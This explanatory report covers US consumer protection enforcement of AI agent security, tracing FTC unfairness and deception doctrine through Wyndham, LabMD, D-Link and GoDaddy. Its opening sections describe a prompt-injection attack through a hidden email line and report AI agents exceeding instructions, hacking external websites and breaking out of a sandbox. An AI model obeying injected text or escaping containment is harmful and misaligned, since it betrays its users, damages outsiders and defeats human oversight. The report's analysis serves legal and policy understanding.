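# Consumer protection enforcement and the security of AI agents in the United States

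## What is an AI agent, and who enforces consumer protection law?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions itself, such as sending email, buying goods or running code. Congress has passed no general law on how secure AI agents must be. However, federal and state consumer protection laws forbid businesses from misleading customers or treating them unfairly, and regulators have long used these laws against companies that failed to protect personal data adequately. In 2026, regulators began to investigate AI companies under the same laws after agents broke into other firms' computer systems. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal laws, and attorneys general are the main enforcers in the states.

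### What an agent does

Suppose an assistant has access to a person's email, calendar and payment card, and the person asks it to book a hotel for a cousin's wedding for under $400. The assistant searches the inbox for the invitation, finds the date, checks the calendar, compares rooms, pays with the card and adds the trip to the calendar. A chatbot could reply with a list of hotels and leave the rest to the user. Unless the company behind the assistant built in an approval step, nobody looks at what it does until it is done.

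*Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a research survey by Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), breaks such work into a loop of five stages in which the agent perceives, plans, acts, reflects on the outcome and learns from it. The survey counts a system as an agent when it has lasting objectives, plans over several steps and uses tools (outside programs such as a web browser or a payment service) to change something in the world. This matters for security because a small early error carries forward. An assistant that misreads the wedding date pays for the wrong night and then moves a meeting to make room for it. The agent also has to hold information worth stealing, including passwords, card details and a memory of what its user has told it.

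An agent usually involves more than one company. The developer trains the AI model that the agent runs on, and the deployer uses the agent to serve its customers or in its own operations. The same firm can be both developer and deployer.

### Three ways its security can fail

An attacker can take over an agent, usually through prompt injection, which hides instructions in material the agent reads so that it follows the attacker instead of its user. This works because the model inside the assistant takes in the user's request and the text of every email as one stream of words, with no dependable way to tell commands from content. An attacker can therefore get the user's bank statements without a password, by sending an email with a line in white type on a white background that tells the assistant to forward the statements to a certain address. Qi and colleagues point out that the same attack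 may make a chatbot give a misleading answer, but can make an agent with tools send data out or run code.

One documented case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office software, that became public in 2025. A specially written email could cause Copilot to expose sensitive data without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft patched the flaw. EchoLeak is evidence that a widely sold product had this weakness, but not that anyone lost data through it.

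An agent can also exceed its authority with no attacker involved. Suppose the assistant finds no room under $400 and books one for $900, or cancels a client meeting to free the date. The user had given it access to the card and the calendar, so no access control failed, but it didn't have permission to use them that way. *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* (Mahmood, 2026) also separates the two problems, listing agents' unpredictable behavior and their exposure to hijacking among the security concerns that slow their adoption, especially in the US government.

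There is less public evidence here. OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies disclosed during 2026 that their agents had gone beyond human instructions and reached the internet, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). These accounts come from the companies whose conduct is in question, and they describe the developers' own agents. A case in which a consumer's assistant overspent on a hotel would be less serious and probably more common.

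Some of the agents in those disclosures went on to hack external websites. This harmed outsiders, meaning people or firms that are not customers of the agent's developer or deployer. In the hotel example, the assistant meets a booking site that blocks automated visitors and gets in through a flaw in the site's software. The user gets a room and has no complaint, but the hotel has suffered a break-in. The best-known real instance is the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by an OpenAI model. Senator Maria Cantwell told the Senate Commerce Committee that the model had broken out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Consumer protection law was designed around people who buy things, so it fits this kind of failure least well.

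### The enforcers

The FTC's main power comes from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. A deceptive practice is a statement, omission or practice likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. If the seller of the email assistant advertises that the assistant never spends money without asking, and the assistant does, the natural charge is deception. If the seller makes no such promise but leaves unfixed a known security flaw that lets thieves reach customers' cards, the charge would be unfairness.

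The FTC enforces Section 5, which does not mention software, through investigations and lawsuits. It does not license products or inspect them before sale. In its *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026), given to a Senate committee on April 15, the agency called itself "a cop on the beat for our markets." Koenig (2026) reported in *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'* that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told lawmakers the same day that the agency would use its existing powers against deceptive AI claims and AI-assisted fraud but should not become an overarching regulator of the technology.

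The AI cases in that testimony show where enforcement stood before the summer. Most concern sellers who exaggerated. Workado advertised a tool that could detect AI-written text with nearly 99% accuracy, but the FTC alleged that it did no better than a coin toss. DoNotPay promoted a "robot lawyer". Several others allegedly promised buyers passive income from AI-powered online stores. These are ordinary false-advertising cases about AI products, quite different from a case in which a stranger's email steers an AI assistant.

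Each state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, enforces a UDAP law, a state statute against unfair or deceptive acts or practices. Many of these statutes are at least as open-ended as Section 5. Alabama's list of forbidden conduct, for example, ends with "any other unconscionable, false, misleading, or deceptive act or practice" in trade or commerce, as Georgetown law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend pointed out to the regulatory news service MLex (2026). Attorneys general can also use the narrower data breach laws that every state has passed, which generally require an organization to tell people when someone has unlawfully obtained their personal information. Before taking on a breach, they weigh how sensitive the data were, how many people it affected, whether the harm continues and how culpable the company was, according to NAAG, their national association. They often act together,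 and groups of states have settled with Target and Uber.

### How a case runs

A news report, a series of complaints or a company's own disclosure may prompt an investigation, which normally begins in private. The FTC did not confirm its inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic until September 30, 2026, after the New York Post reported that it had been under way for months.

The agency's staff can then issue a civil investigative demand, a compulsory request for documents or testimony that comes before any lawsuit. A company that objects may petition the commissioners to withdraw it. In March 2026 the commissioners refused such petitions from three medical associations, which had received demands in January over gender-related treatment of minors. That dispute was still in the courts in April. A state attorney general can use a subpoena for the same purpose, as Alabama's Steve Marshall did with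 OpenAI in August 2026.

Most investigations that result in action lead to a complaint, which states what the agency believes the company did and which law that broke. A complaint contains only allegations. The FTC can bring it before an administrative judge inside the agency or, in many cases, before a federal court. Very often the company has already agreed to settle, and the complaint and settlement are published together. The settlement is a consent order, in which the company accepts binding duties, usually without admitting that it broke the law.

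The FTC sued Air AI in August 2025, alleging that it had misled small businesses about the money they would make with its "conversational AI". In March 2026 the agency announced a settlement that bans the company and its owners from marketing business opportunities. Amazon settled a case over Prime subscriptions during the trial. Uber was still fighting its subscription case in the spring of 2026, a year after the FTC filed it, and by then 21 states and the District of Columbia had joined as plaintiffs. In *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*, Mufarrige (2026), speaking as head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, described the agency's policy as litigating whenever it cannot get a settlement in the public interest.

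Frequent settlements make it harder to learn the law from past cases. A consent order binds only the company that signed it, and no judge has tested the legal theory behind it. Other companies still read these orders closely because they are the best available guide to what the agency will object to next.

The guidance developers take from consent orders can also change, because the FTC can set those orders aside. In 2024 the FTC obtained a consent order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. Ferguson, then a commissioner in the minority, dissented. In December 2025, with Ferguson as chair, the agency set the order aside, about a year after it took effect. Mufarrige said the original complaint had not alleged facts that made injury likely and had ignored the obvious benefits of the technology.

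### The claim that enforcement already sets the rules

In 2026, some lawyers and officials argued that the lack of a federal statute matters less than it seems because regulators can apply existing law to agents case by case. The strong form of this argument is that such enforcement already sets the rules for the security of AI agents.

Zweifel-Keegan comes closest to that strong form in *A view from DC*, an October 2026 opinion column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP. Ferguson had told a Reuters event in late September that existing law comes first, that an agent is a tool whose user is responsible for it, and that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan reads the last remark as creating a de facto federal standard under which a business will need tamper-proof logs of who authorized a task, what permissions the agent had and which limits the software enforced. On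 this reading, the seller of the email assistant must be able to show that the user set a ceiling of $400 and what happened to it. This may well be a good forecast of what FTC investigators will ask for, but it is weak as a statement of law because it rests on a conference remark and no order or judgment yet supports it.

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, makes a broader argument. In a September 2026 post, reported in *A Reminder From Lina Khan* (Wright, 2026), she wrote that law enforcers already have the authority to charge companies and their chief executives over dangerous or defective products, and that "there's no AI exemption from laws already on the books". Her op-ed on the same theme is the subject of an NPR interview, *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI* (Aslam, Jarenwattananon and Summers, 2026). Vivian Dong of Legal Advocates for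 Safe Science and Technology, who supports the states, told MLex that UDAP laws are a promising route. She suggested comparing what OpenAI has published about its safety practices with what it does. *US federal, state officials fighting AI cyber threats with existing laws* (Miller, 2026) reports that panelists at a Colorado conference in August said officials were already taking this kind of approach.

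Khan's point is about power, but a regulator can have ample power to punish without having told anyone in advance what to do. In *Are Existing Consumer Protections Enough for AI?*, Brennen, Frazier and Vinals Musquera (2025) accept that broadly worded UDAP statutes plausibly cover AI, in their case AI used in lending, but object that such laws are reactive. The laws require no audits or assessments beforehand, and enforcement may not come until someone has been hurt. Wilf-Townsend thinks the states are right to investigate under flexible laws, but that it would be a mistake to conclude that new laws are unnecessary. Khan herself called on Congress in October to help regulate AI, as ABC News reported in *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

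Alan Raul, who heads the Future of Privacy Forum and teaches at Harvard Law School, told MLex that it would be a "stretch" to apply consumer protection law to a noncommercial internal test, such as the one behind the Hugging Face intrusion, that did not affect consumers directly.

The modest version of the claim is that Section 5 and the UDAP laws can apply to a company whose agent fails. The more demanding version holds only if the company building the email assistant can work out from orders against other firms, over other products, which safeguards it must install before launch.

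## When does weak security count as an unfair or deceptive practice?

Weak security violates Section 5 only if it is unfair, because the protection was too poor for the risk, or deceptive, because the company overstated its protection. The FTC has brought data security cases since 2005, and nearly all have settled. Much of the case law comes from three companies that contested the FTC's claims in court: the hotel group Wyndham, the medical laboratory LabMD, and D-Link, which sells routers and internet-connected cameras.

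### Where the unfairness test came from

The FTC Act of 1914 banned "unfair methods of competition", and Congress chose not to list them. A Senate committee reasoned that it could write 20 unfair practices into the law and people could still invent others, as Judge Ambro recounted in the Third Circuit's *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015). Several early court decisions applied the ban only to practices that hurt competitors, so in 1938 Congress added a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", which protects consumers directly.

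The FTC worked out the meaning of "unfair" case by case until 1964, when it listed its criteria in a document on cigarette advertising. It asked whether a practice offended established public policy, whether it was immoral or unscrupulous, and whether it substantially injured consumers. The Supreme Court cited these criteria with apparent approval in 1972, and the agency grew bolder. In 1978 it tried to ban all advertising aimed at children, partly on the ground that such advertising was immoral. Judge Tjoflat (2018) recalls in *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* that Congress responded by refusing to fund the agency, which shut down for several days. In a 2003 speech that the FTC published, Howard Beales, then head of its consumer protection bureau, called the agency's conduct in the 1970s a misuse of the unfairness power.

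In December 1980 all five commissioners signed a letter to two senators that became known as the policy statement on unfairness. The FTC (1980) made consumer injury the main question, dropped immorality as a separate ground, and kept public policy mostly as evidence of whether a practice does harm. Congress put the injury test into the statute in 1994, as section 45(n) of Title 15. The FTC now has "no authority" to call a practice unfair unless it shows that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. Congress also barred the agency from using public policy as the primary basis for a finding of unfairness.

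### What the agency has to show

Substantial injury usually means lost money, as when sellers pressure people into buying things they do not want, an example the commissioners gave. Risks to health and safety count too, and the FTC had once acted against a company that gave away razor blades in a way that could let small children get them. Hurt feelings ordinarily do not count, and neither do "trivial or merely speculative harms". But the commissioners added in a footnote that an injury can be substantial if it does a small harm to many people or raises "a significant risk of concrete harm". Security failures often cause injuries of these kinds. Each customer whose card number is stolen may lose only a few dollars and an afternoon on the phone, and an exposed file may put people at risk even if no thief ever opens it.

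An injury meets the legal test for unfairness only if consumers could not reasonably avoid it. This requirement assumes that shoppers normally protect themselves by comparing products and picking the best, and the FTC steps in when a seller interferes with that choice. In one old case, a heating company's servicemen took customers' furnaces apart and refused to reassemble them until the owners bought parts or services. The commissioners accepted that people can in some sense avoid any injury, for example by hiring experts to test every product before buying, but thought this too expensive to expect of anyone. Most security cases easily meet the requirement. A hotel guest, for example, cannot inspect the hotel's network before handing over a card. A company would have a better argument if the customer had switched off a protection that it had offered and clearly explained.

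Weighing benefits means looking at a practice's net effect. A seller who leaves out complex technical data makes it harder for buyers to choose, but may also be able to charge less. The commissioners said they would also count the burdens of a remedy, including paperwork and weaker incentives to innovate. The benefit of weak security is mostly the money it saves, some of which may reach customers as lower prices. Convenience also counts, since every extra login step takes customers' time.

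### Wyndham and the cost of a safeguard

Wyndham licensed its brand to about 90 independently owned hotels and ran the network that linked their booking and payment systems to its data center in Phoenix. Hackers broke into that network three times. In April 2008 they entered through the local network of a Phoenix hotel and guessed logins and passwords until they reached an administrator account. They took unencrypted data on more than 500,000 accounts and sent it to a domain in Russia. In March 2009 they took the card details of about 50,000 people from 39 hotels. According to the FTC, Wyndham did not notice for two months, until customers complained of fraudulent charges. In late 2009 hackers took card details from about 69,000 more customers at 28 hotels, and Wyndham heard of it in January 2010 from a credit card company.

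The FTC sued Wyndham in 2012, alleging that the breaches affected more than 619,000 consumers and led to at least $10.6 million in fraud. It alleged that Wyndham let hotels store card numbers in readable text, that at least one system used "micros" (its manufacturer's name) as both user name and password, and that there were no firewalls between the hotels' systems, the corporate network and the internet. The FTC also alleged that one hotel connected to the network with an operating system that hadn't received a security update in more than three years. After the first attack, it said, Wyndham did not check its network for the hackers' malware, and later found the same malware on more than 30 hotels' systems.

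The trial court refused to dismiss the case, and Wyndham appealed on the unfairness charge. At that stage the judges had to take the FTC's allegations as true. Wyndham argued that a business does not treat its customers unfairly when the business is itself a victim of crime. The judges could think of no authority for this. A company can be liable for harm that someone else inflicts if the harm was foreseeable, and Wyndham did not claim that the break-ins were unforeseeable. Wyndham also warned that the FTC would next regulate the locks on hotel room doors and sue supermarkets that were slow to sweep up banana peels. Judge Ambro replied that a supermarket that left out enough peels for 619,000 customers to fall would hardly deserve immunity. The court also rejected the argument that Congress, by passing narrower privacy laws on credit reports, financial institutions and children's websites,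 had shown that Section 5 did not cover cybersecurity.

The judges described the unfairness test as a cost-benefit analysis. A court considers how likely harm is at the company's existing level of security, how large the harm would be, and what stronger security would cost consumers. They wrote no equation, but for a single missing safeguard their description amounts to this:

(p₀ − p₁) × L > C

Here p₀ is the probability of harm without the safeguard and p₁ the probability with it. L is the size of the harm that consumers could not reasonably avoid. C is the cost of the safeguard, including any higher prices or lost convenience for customers. If the left side is larger, a company that left out the safeguard fails the test. The inequality is close to the one Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947 for deciding whether a person has been negligent.

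The Wyndham case illustrates how this works, although the probabilities have to be made up. Fraud of $10.6 million spread over 619,000 people is about $17 each, so the third break-in, with 69,000 victims, would account for about $1.18 million. Suppose that after two break-ins the chance of another was 50%, and that firewalls would have cut it to 10%. The firewalls were then worth 0.4 × $1.18 million, or about $470,000, which is a little over $5,000 for each of the 90 hotels. Wyndham would have needed to show that they cost more than that. Replacing the password "micros" costs almost nothing, so even a tiny reduction in risk would justify it.

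The fraud total is only a rough stand-in for L. Card issuers probably refunded some of the charges, and the statute counts injury to consumers. But the FTC also alleged losses that nobody reimbursed and time people spent sorting out their accounts. A court would also have to ask what Wyndham could have expected beforehand. The FTC took this view in its LabMD decision, where it judged risk "at the time the practice occurred, not on the basis of actual future outcomes", as quoted by the law blog Password Protected (2016). Whether a hacker got in therefore doesn't settle the test, either for a company with terrible security that got lucky or for a careful one breached by a very skilled hacker.

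### The fair-notice defense

Wyndham's other main argument was that the FTC had never told it which security practices were required. The Constitution's due process clause bars the government from punishing people under a law that gives them no fair notice of what it forbids. Wyndham said it had a right to know the FTC's requirements with "ascertainable certainty." Courts apply that strict standard when they defer to an agency's reading of a law or regulation. But Wyndham had also insisted, seven times by the court's count, that the FTC had issued nothing that deserved deference, and the judges held it to that position. If the court was interpreting the statute for itself, Wyndham had a right only to notice of what the statute means. Because the statute is a civil law that regulates business, it was enough that Wyndham could reasonably foresee that a court might find its conduct covered.

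On the facts alleged, this was not a close case. The FTC alleged that Wyndham had no firewall at critical points and no encryption at all for certain customer files, not merely that these protections were weak. In 2007 the agency had published a guide for businesses that recommended firewalls, strong passwords and a plan for responding to breaches, and suggested encrypting sensitive files. Before the first attack it had also filed four or five complaints about similar failings at other companies. The court compared one of these, against the payment processor CardSystems, with the Wyndham complaint and found a close match for every allegation. After the second break-in, Ambro wrote, it should have been "painfully clear" to Wyndham that a court could rule against it.

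The court agreed with Wyndham that the FTC's consent orders "were of little use" for working out what Section 5 specifically requires, because the companies that sign them admit nothing and the terms concern future conduct. The FTC's complaints were more informative and helped its case more, because the commissioners vote on each one and so show which practices they think fail the test. But the judges conceded that it may be unfair to expect a company in 2008 to have read the complaints.

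The Wyndham decision confirmed that the FTC can treat poor cybersecurity as an unfair practice without first writing rules about it. The court did not decide whether Wyndham's practices were unfair, and it did not list the safeguards a company must have.

### When nobody can show a loss

Wyndham's customers had lost money, but no one could prove that the leak at LabMD had cost patients anything. LabMD tested samples for cancer and held personal information on more than 750,000 patients. In 2005 its billing manager apparently installed LimeWire, a program for sharing music and videos, on her work computer, against company policy. She had set it to share her "My Documents" folder with a network that had two to five million people logged in at any given time. Between July 2007 and May 2008 the folder held a 1,718-page file with the names, birth dates, Social Security numbers and test codes of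 9,300 people.

Tiversa was the only outside company known to have found the file there. The security firm searched such networks for sensitive files and then tried to sell its services to the companies they came from. According to the Eleventh Circuit's *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2016), an early ruling in the case, Tiversa falsely told LabMD that other people were searching for the file and downloading it, then reported LabMD to the FTC when the company refused to buy anything, hoping that fear of the agency would bring in customers.

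The FTC filed a complaint against LabMD in 2013. An administrative law judge dismissed it because the agency's lawyers had not proved that LabMD's security had caused substantial injury or was likely to. The commissioners reversed that decision in July 2016. They held that the disclosure of medical information was a privacy injury in itself, and that leaving the file on LimeWire had been likely to cause substantial injury even if no thief ever obtained it.

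To reach the second conclusion, they had to decide how probable an injury must be to count as "likely". According to the law firm WilmerHale, they decided that a practice can be unfair even if the chance of injury is low, provided the injury would be large. Their main example was the agency's earlier case against International Harvester. They cited it for the principle that failing to warn of a risk below 0.001 percent could be unfair when the accident might kill or disfigure someone.

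This reading treats the statute much like the formula above, in which a small chance of a very large loss can outweigh the cost of a simple precaution. But Congress also included the word "likely", which the formula doesn't account for. Suppose there was a one percent chance that identity thieves would find the exposed file and cost each of the 9,300 patients $1,000. The expected loss is $93,000, far more than the cost of deleting LimeWire. If "likely" means only that the risk is significant, the FTC can win. If it sets a minimum probability, one percent probably falls short, and the FTC loses before anyone compares costs.

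The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, leaned toward requiring a minimum likelihood of harm. In November 2016 it let LabMD delay complying with the FTC's order during its appeal, and said it did not read "likely" to include "something that has a low likelihood". It also doubted that a privacy harm with no tangible consequences could count, pointing to the 1980 policy statement and a 1993 Senate report that ruled out purely emotional harm. The policy statement could support either side. The court quoted the statement's sentence excluding speculative harms, while FTC staff lawyers mainly argued, in a brief the FTC published, that "a significant risk of concrete harm" is enough, a phrase from the footnote to that sentence.

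This was a preliminary ruling, for which LabMD had only to raise a serious legal question, and the court's final decision did not settle the point. But the judges expressed these doubts even though they assumed they had to accept any reasonable FTC reading of the statute. The Supreme Court has since overturned that doctrine, known as *Chevron* deference, as Sharma and Rozenshtein (2024) note in *Regulatory Approaches to AI Liability*. The FTC would therefore have a harder time defending its view of "likely" today. Sharma and Rozenshtein also see agencies as having an advantage over private plaintiffs, because agencies can act on potential risks without first finding an injured person. The FTC does not need an injured person to sue, but in an unfairness case it still has to prove that injury was likely.

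The same problem arose with D-Link in 2017. The FTC alleged that D-Link's routers and cameras had widely known flaws, including login credentials written permanently into the software, which anyone who discovered them could use. It said that attackers "could compromise" a router with simple tools and get at tax returns and other files. In *Federal Trade Commission v. D-Link Systems, Inc*, Judge James Donato of the Northern District of California dismissed the unfairness charge, finding "a mere possibility of injury at best". The FTC had not identified one person whose data or camera an intruder had reached. Donato found this more striking because the FTC said that the flaws dated from 2011 and that it had investigated thoroughly. He contrasted the case with Wyndham, where the FTC could point to stolen data and fraudulent charges.

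Donato ruled on what a complaint has to contain, not that the FTC must wait for a theft. He gave the agency a chance to amend its complaint and rejected D-Link's broader arguments that Section 5 does not cover data security and that the FTC had to adopt rules first. Evidence that hackers were already attacking similar routers might have been enough. Because Donato is a trial judge, his decision does not bind other courts, but it shows the risk the FTC takes when it charges unfairness over a flaw that nobody is known to have exploited.

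### An order too vague to enforce

In a June 2018 opinion by Judge Tjoflat, the Eleventh Circuit struck down the FTC's order against LabMD, which had been out of business for more than four years. The order required the company to create a "comprehensive information security program" that was "reasonably designed" to protect personal information, and to maintain it until at least 2036.

The judge did not decide whether LabMD had acted unfairly. He thought the FTC had taken its standard from negligence law, which makes people liable for harm they carelessly cause. He assumed for the sake of argument that negligently failing to protect patients' privacy was an unfair practice, then considered the FTC's order. He therefore did not rule on whether the leak was a substantial injury or whether further harm was likely.

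He did suggest in a footnote that a practice must not only cause substantial injury but also be unfair under a well-established legal standard in a statute, the Constitution or the common law. This is hard to reconcile with the 1980 policy statement, in which the commissioners wrote that consumer injury "by itself" can be sufficient, or with the 1994 statute, under which public policy can support a finding of unfairness but can't be its primary basis. The Third Circuit had noted in Wyndham's case that the statute might leave room for further requirements, but it accepted none that Wyndham proposed. Even if other courts followed the footnote, the requirement might change little in cases about careless security, because the FTC could usually point to negligence law.

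The FTC's order failed because LabMD could not tell from it what to do. Tjoflat imagined the FTC asking a court to punish LabMD for leaving some measure, "x", out of its security program. LabMD's expert says that a reasonable program does not need "x", and an equally qualified FTC expert says that it does. The order does not mention "x", so the judge cannot choose between them, and the FTC cannot prove a violation. If the judge ordered LabMD to add "x" anyway, the FTC could return and demand "y", then "z", until the court was managing LabMD's security for the agency. Because penalties could reach $41,484 for each violation, or for each day of a continuing one, Tjoflat thought that enforcing such an imprecise order could violate due process.

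A narrower order might have survived. The FTC knew how the file had leaked, and Judge Tjoflat wrote that the agency could have ordered LabMD to prevent employees from installing unauthorized programs. Instead, the FTC used the LimeWire incident to challenge the laboratory's entire security program.

The two appeals courts' rulings on whether "reasonable" security is too vague don't conflict, because the courts were answering different questions. In Wyndham, the Third Circuit considered how clear the law must be before the government can sue a company for breaking it, and concluded that businesses have to accept some close calls. LabMD challenged an order directed at one company, with heavy penalties for violating it, and courts require much more precision in such orders. The FTC can therefore accuse a company of unreasonable security in general terms, but if it wins, its order has to spell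 out what the company must do.

### Why a broken promise is easier to prove

The FTC set out its approach to deception in another letter to Congress, the policy statement of October 1983. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and is material, meaning that it would probably affect what they buy or do. The FTC (2016) repeated this definition in a later policy statement, and courts use it too. The agency can win without showing that anyone lost money, because it has to show only that customers were likely to be misled by a material claim. Fair (2019), an FTC attorney, writes in an outline of the agency's powers that the FTC "need not prove actual injury". Nor does it have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone or that a particular customer relied on the claim, according to an appeals court decision that the agency cited against D-Link.

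It is also often easy to prove that a claim was material. The FTC presumes that an express claim mattered to customers and leaves the company to show otherwise, according to the legal reference work *Deceptive and Unfair Practices*. The FTC applies the same presumption to claims about safety.

A deception claim lets the FTC avoid most of the analysis that an unfairness claim requires. To prove unfairness, the agency may have to estimate how likely an attack was, how much customers would have lost and how much a safeguard would have helped. To prove deception, it compares what the company said with what it did. Wyndham told customers in its privacy policy that it used 128-bit encryption and took commercially reasonable steps to maintain firewalls. The FTC alleged that hotels kept card numbers in readable text. If they did, a court could find the encryption statement misleading without estimating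 anyone's losses. Wyndham's appeal did not cover the deception charge, so the Third Circuit did not rule on it.

A specific promise is easier to compare with what the company did. Wyndham also said that it followed "industry standard practices", and the FTC would need evidence of what the industry did to show that this was false. If a company promises only "reasonable" security, the two sides must again argue about what is reasonable, although the FTC still doesn't have to prove injury. The FTC could easily use payment records to check a promise that the email assistant will never spend money without asking.

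The difference between unfairness and deception mattered in D-Link, where the FTC based both kinds of charge on the same flaws in the same devices and had no known victims for either. The unfairness charge failed, but three of the five deception charges went forward. D-Link had advertised "the latest wireless security features" and "the best possible encryption". Donato held that the FTC had explained well enough why statements like these were misleading, and that a disclaimer leaving readers to judge D-Link's security information for themselves did not defeat the charges.

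Deception charges can also be hard to bring. Donato required the FTC to plead them with the detail that federal courts demand in fraud cases, the "who, what, when, where and how", and the other two charges failed to meet that standard. The FTC relied on the word "SECURITY" in the corner of one brochure, but the product was a home security camera, and no reasonable buyer would take the word as a promise about hackers. The remaining materials looked more misleading, but the agency had not said when D-Link used them. A company can also avoid much of the risk by saying little. Omissions can count as deception, but it is harder to show that silence misled people than that a false statement did.

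The FTC can also use a false promise to support an unfairness charge. It argued that Wyndham's guests could not have protected themselves by choosing another hotel, because the privacy policy had told them their data was safe. The Third Circuit found this plausible. Donato suggested how the FTC might have saved its unfairness case against D-Link. He reasoned that people who buy a device that is less secure than advertised have not got what they paid for, and that this loss, added up over many buyers, would probably come close to a substantial injury even if no one broke into the devices. The FTC could not use this argument because it had deliberately kept its unfairness charge separate from D-Link's advertising. The case settled before any court ruled on the idea, with no finding of liability, as D-Link's lawyers stressed in the Cause of Action Institute's *Settlement in Federal Trade Commission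 v. D-Link Systems*.

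## What has the FTC required as reasonable security?

The courts explained how to judge a company's security but never listed the safeguards it needs. Lawyers and engineers look for those in the complaints and consent orders from the FTC's settlements. These documents show what the agency means by reasonable security, the level of protection it expects of a firm given the risk, the sensitivity of the information it holds, and the cost of safeguards.

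### Forty-seven cases

The most systematic reading of the settlements is DFRLab's *“Reasonable” Cybersecurity in Forty-Seven Cases*, published in 2024 by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. It started with 306 cases in the FTC's online library that the agency had categorized as consumer protection and tagged "privacy and security". It kept only cases involving a flaw in a computer system or an intrusion by an outsider, which excluded careless disposal of records, physical theft and leaks by insiders. It also dropped every case that relied on a narrower statute, such as the one on children's websites, to show how far Section 5 goes by itself.

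That left 47 cases, beginning with a 2002 settlement over Microsoft's claims about its security. The earliest cases charged only deception, and the first unfairness charges came a few years later. To find out what the FTC considers unreasonable, the researchers read the complaints by hand, sorted the alleged failures into categories and checked the sorting with keyword searches. They left out three complaints that concerned only a specific false claim. The remaining 44 all contain the word "reasonable".

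| Alleged failure | Complaints (of 44) |
|---|---|
| Storing consumer data without encryption | 20 |
| Leaving commonly known software flaws open to attack | 17 |
| Poor monitoring or control of access to the network | 14 |
| Too little security training for staff | 12 |
| Too little testing or auditing | 11 |
| Weak passwords | 10 |
| Keeping data with no further need for it | 10 |
| No adequate written security program | 10 |
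| Letting staff reach data their jobs did not require | 8 |
| Not overseeing service providers | 8 |
| No process for handling outside reports of flaws | 5 |
| Late or missing software updates | 5 |
| No multi-factor authentication | 3 |

The counts are approximate. For example, the note supporting the count of ten complaints about written programs lists only seven companies, two of them twice. The complaints contain allegations, almost none of which a court has examined.

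The FTC has cited some security failures for decades. Nine complaints, the first against the clothing company Guess in 2003 and the latest in 2023, concern SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an ordinary web form and the site runs them. Other expectations have changed. Between 2008 and 2011 the FTC faulted four companies for not making people change their passwords regularly. Researchers then found that forced changes did little for security, an FTC blog post in 2016 suggested rethinking them, and no later complaint in the study includes that charge. All three complaints about a lack of multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, date from 2022 or later.

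To show that a company's security was unreasonable, the FTC usually presents two kinds of evidence, which correspond to the two sides of the cost-benefit test from the Wyndham case. It shows that the company could have foreseen the harm, because security experts had published warnings or other firms had suffered the same attack. It also shows that a fix was cheap. In its case against TRENDnet, which sold internet-connected cameras, the FTC alleged that free software for protecting stored logins had been available since 2008. The FTC also cites its own earlier complaints. In its 2022 complaint against Drizly, an alcohol delivery service, it pointed out that it had already described several of the same mistakes in its 2018 complaint against Uber.

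DFRLab found that the FTC's output was steady under successive leaders but small, at 47 cases in 22 years, or about two a year. A few dozen staff in one division choose new cases and also supervise old orders. Most orders last 20 years, so the supervisory work grows even if the staff does not. The FTC therefore has to choose representative cases and hope that other firms take notice. DFRLab doubts that firms have enough reason to, because a first violation of Section 5 normally brings no fine. The study has little to offer on systems that misuse access they legitimately hold, because it excludes leaks by insiders.

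The FTC's cases since the study include those against GoDaddy, Illusory Systems and the school software company Illuminate Education. The first two show the range of what the FTC now treats as a security failure.

### GoDaddy

GoDaddy hosts websites for about five million customers. Many are small businesses whose sites share servers, and GoDaddy maintains the underlying software for them. The company advertised "award-winning security" and told customers that its security team monitored their sites around the clock.

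The FTC alleged in *In the Matter of GoDaddy Inc* that the company's main inventory tool covered only about 15,000 of its roughly 450,000 devices in September 2020. A year earlier, 30,000 of its shared servers had been running operating systems so old that their makers no longer issued security updates, and GoDaddy had no plan for replacing them. The FTC also alleged that GoDaddy kept some activity logs for seven days, though its own policy required a year, and that since 2015 it had run only one penetration test, a simulated attack, on each part of the shared hosting service. Until the spring of 2020, employees could log in and administer customers' sites without multi-factor authentication.

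In October 2019 an intruder got into GoDaddy's shared servers, probably through a neighboring service whose customers had to install their own updates. GoDaddy had linked the two, so customers who neglected updates put others at risk. Nobody noticed the intrusion for six months. Then an attacker, possibly a different one, knocked GoDaddy's home page offline, and the company hired an outside firm to search its network. The firm found that someone had replaced files on about 45,000 servers with versions that recorded logins. The intruder had collected the logins of about 28,000 customers and 199 employees. While GoDaddy was trying to shut the intruder out, a second kind of malicious file captured about 1,000 payment card numbers.

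GoDaddy discovered the second breach in November 2021. Someone had used a stolen login to request the records of 1.2 million customers through an online tool built for GoDaddy's customer service staff. The tool could supply passwords and private encryption keys. GoDaddy had numbered its customers in sequence, which made it easy to request one record after another, and its logs lacked the detail needed to determine what the intruder had taken from each customer. In December 2022, GoDaddy found that an intruder, whom it believed to be the same one as in 2019, had returned through a malicious file that had remained after the first cleanup. Some visitors to customers' websites were redirected to pornography or to pages accusing the site's owner of copyright infringement. GoDaddy learned of both of these breaches because customers contacted it.

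Count I charged GoDaddy with unfairness for failing to protect the shared servers. Count II charged deception in its advertising. Count III charged deception in its statement that it followed Privacy Shield, a framework for transferring personal data from Europe whose principles include reasonable security. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak voted for the settlement but dissented on Count III.

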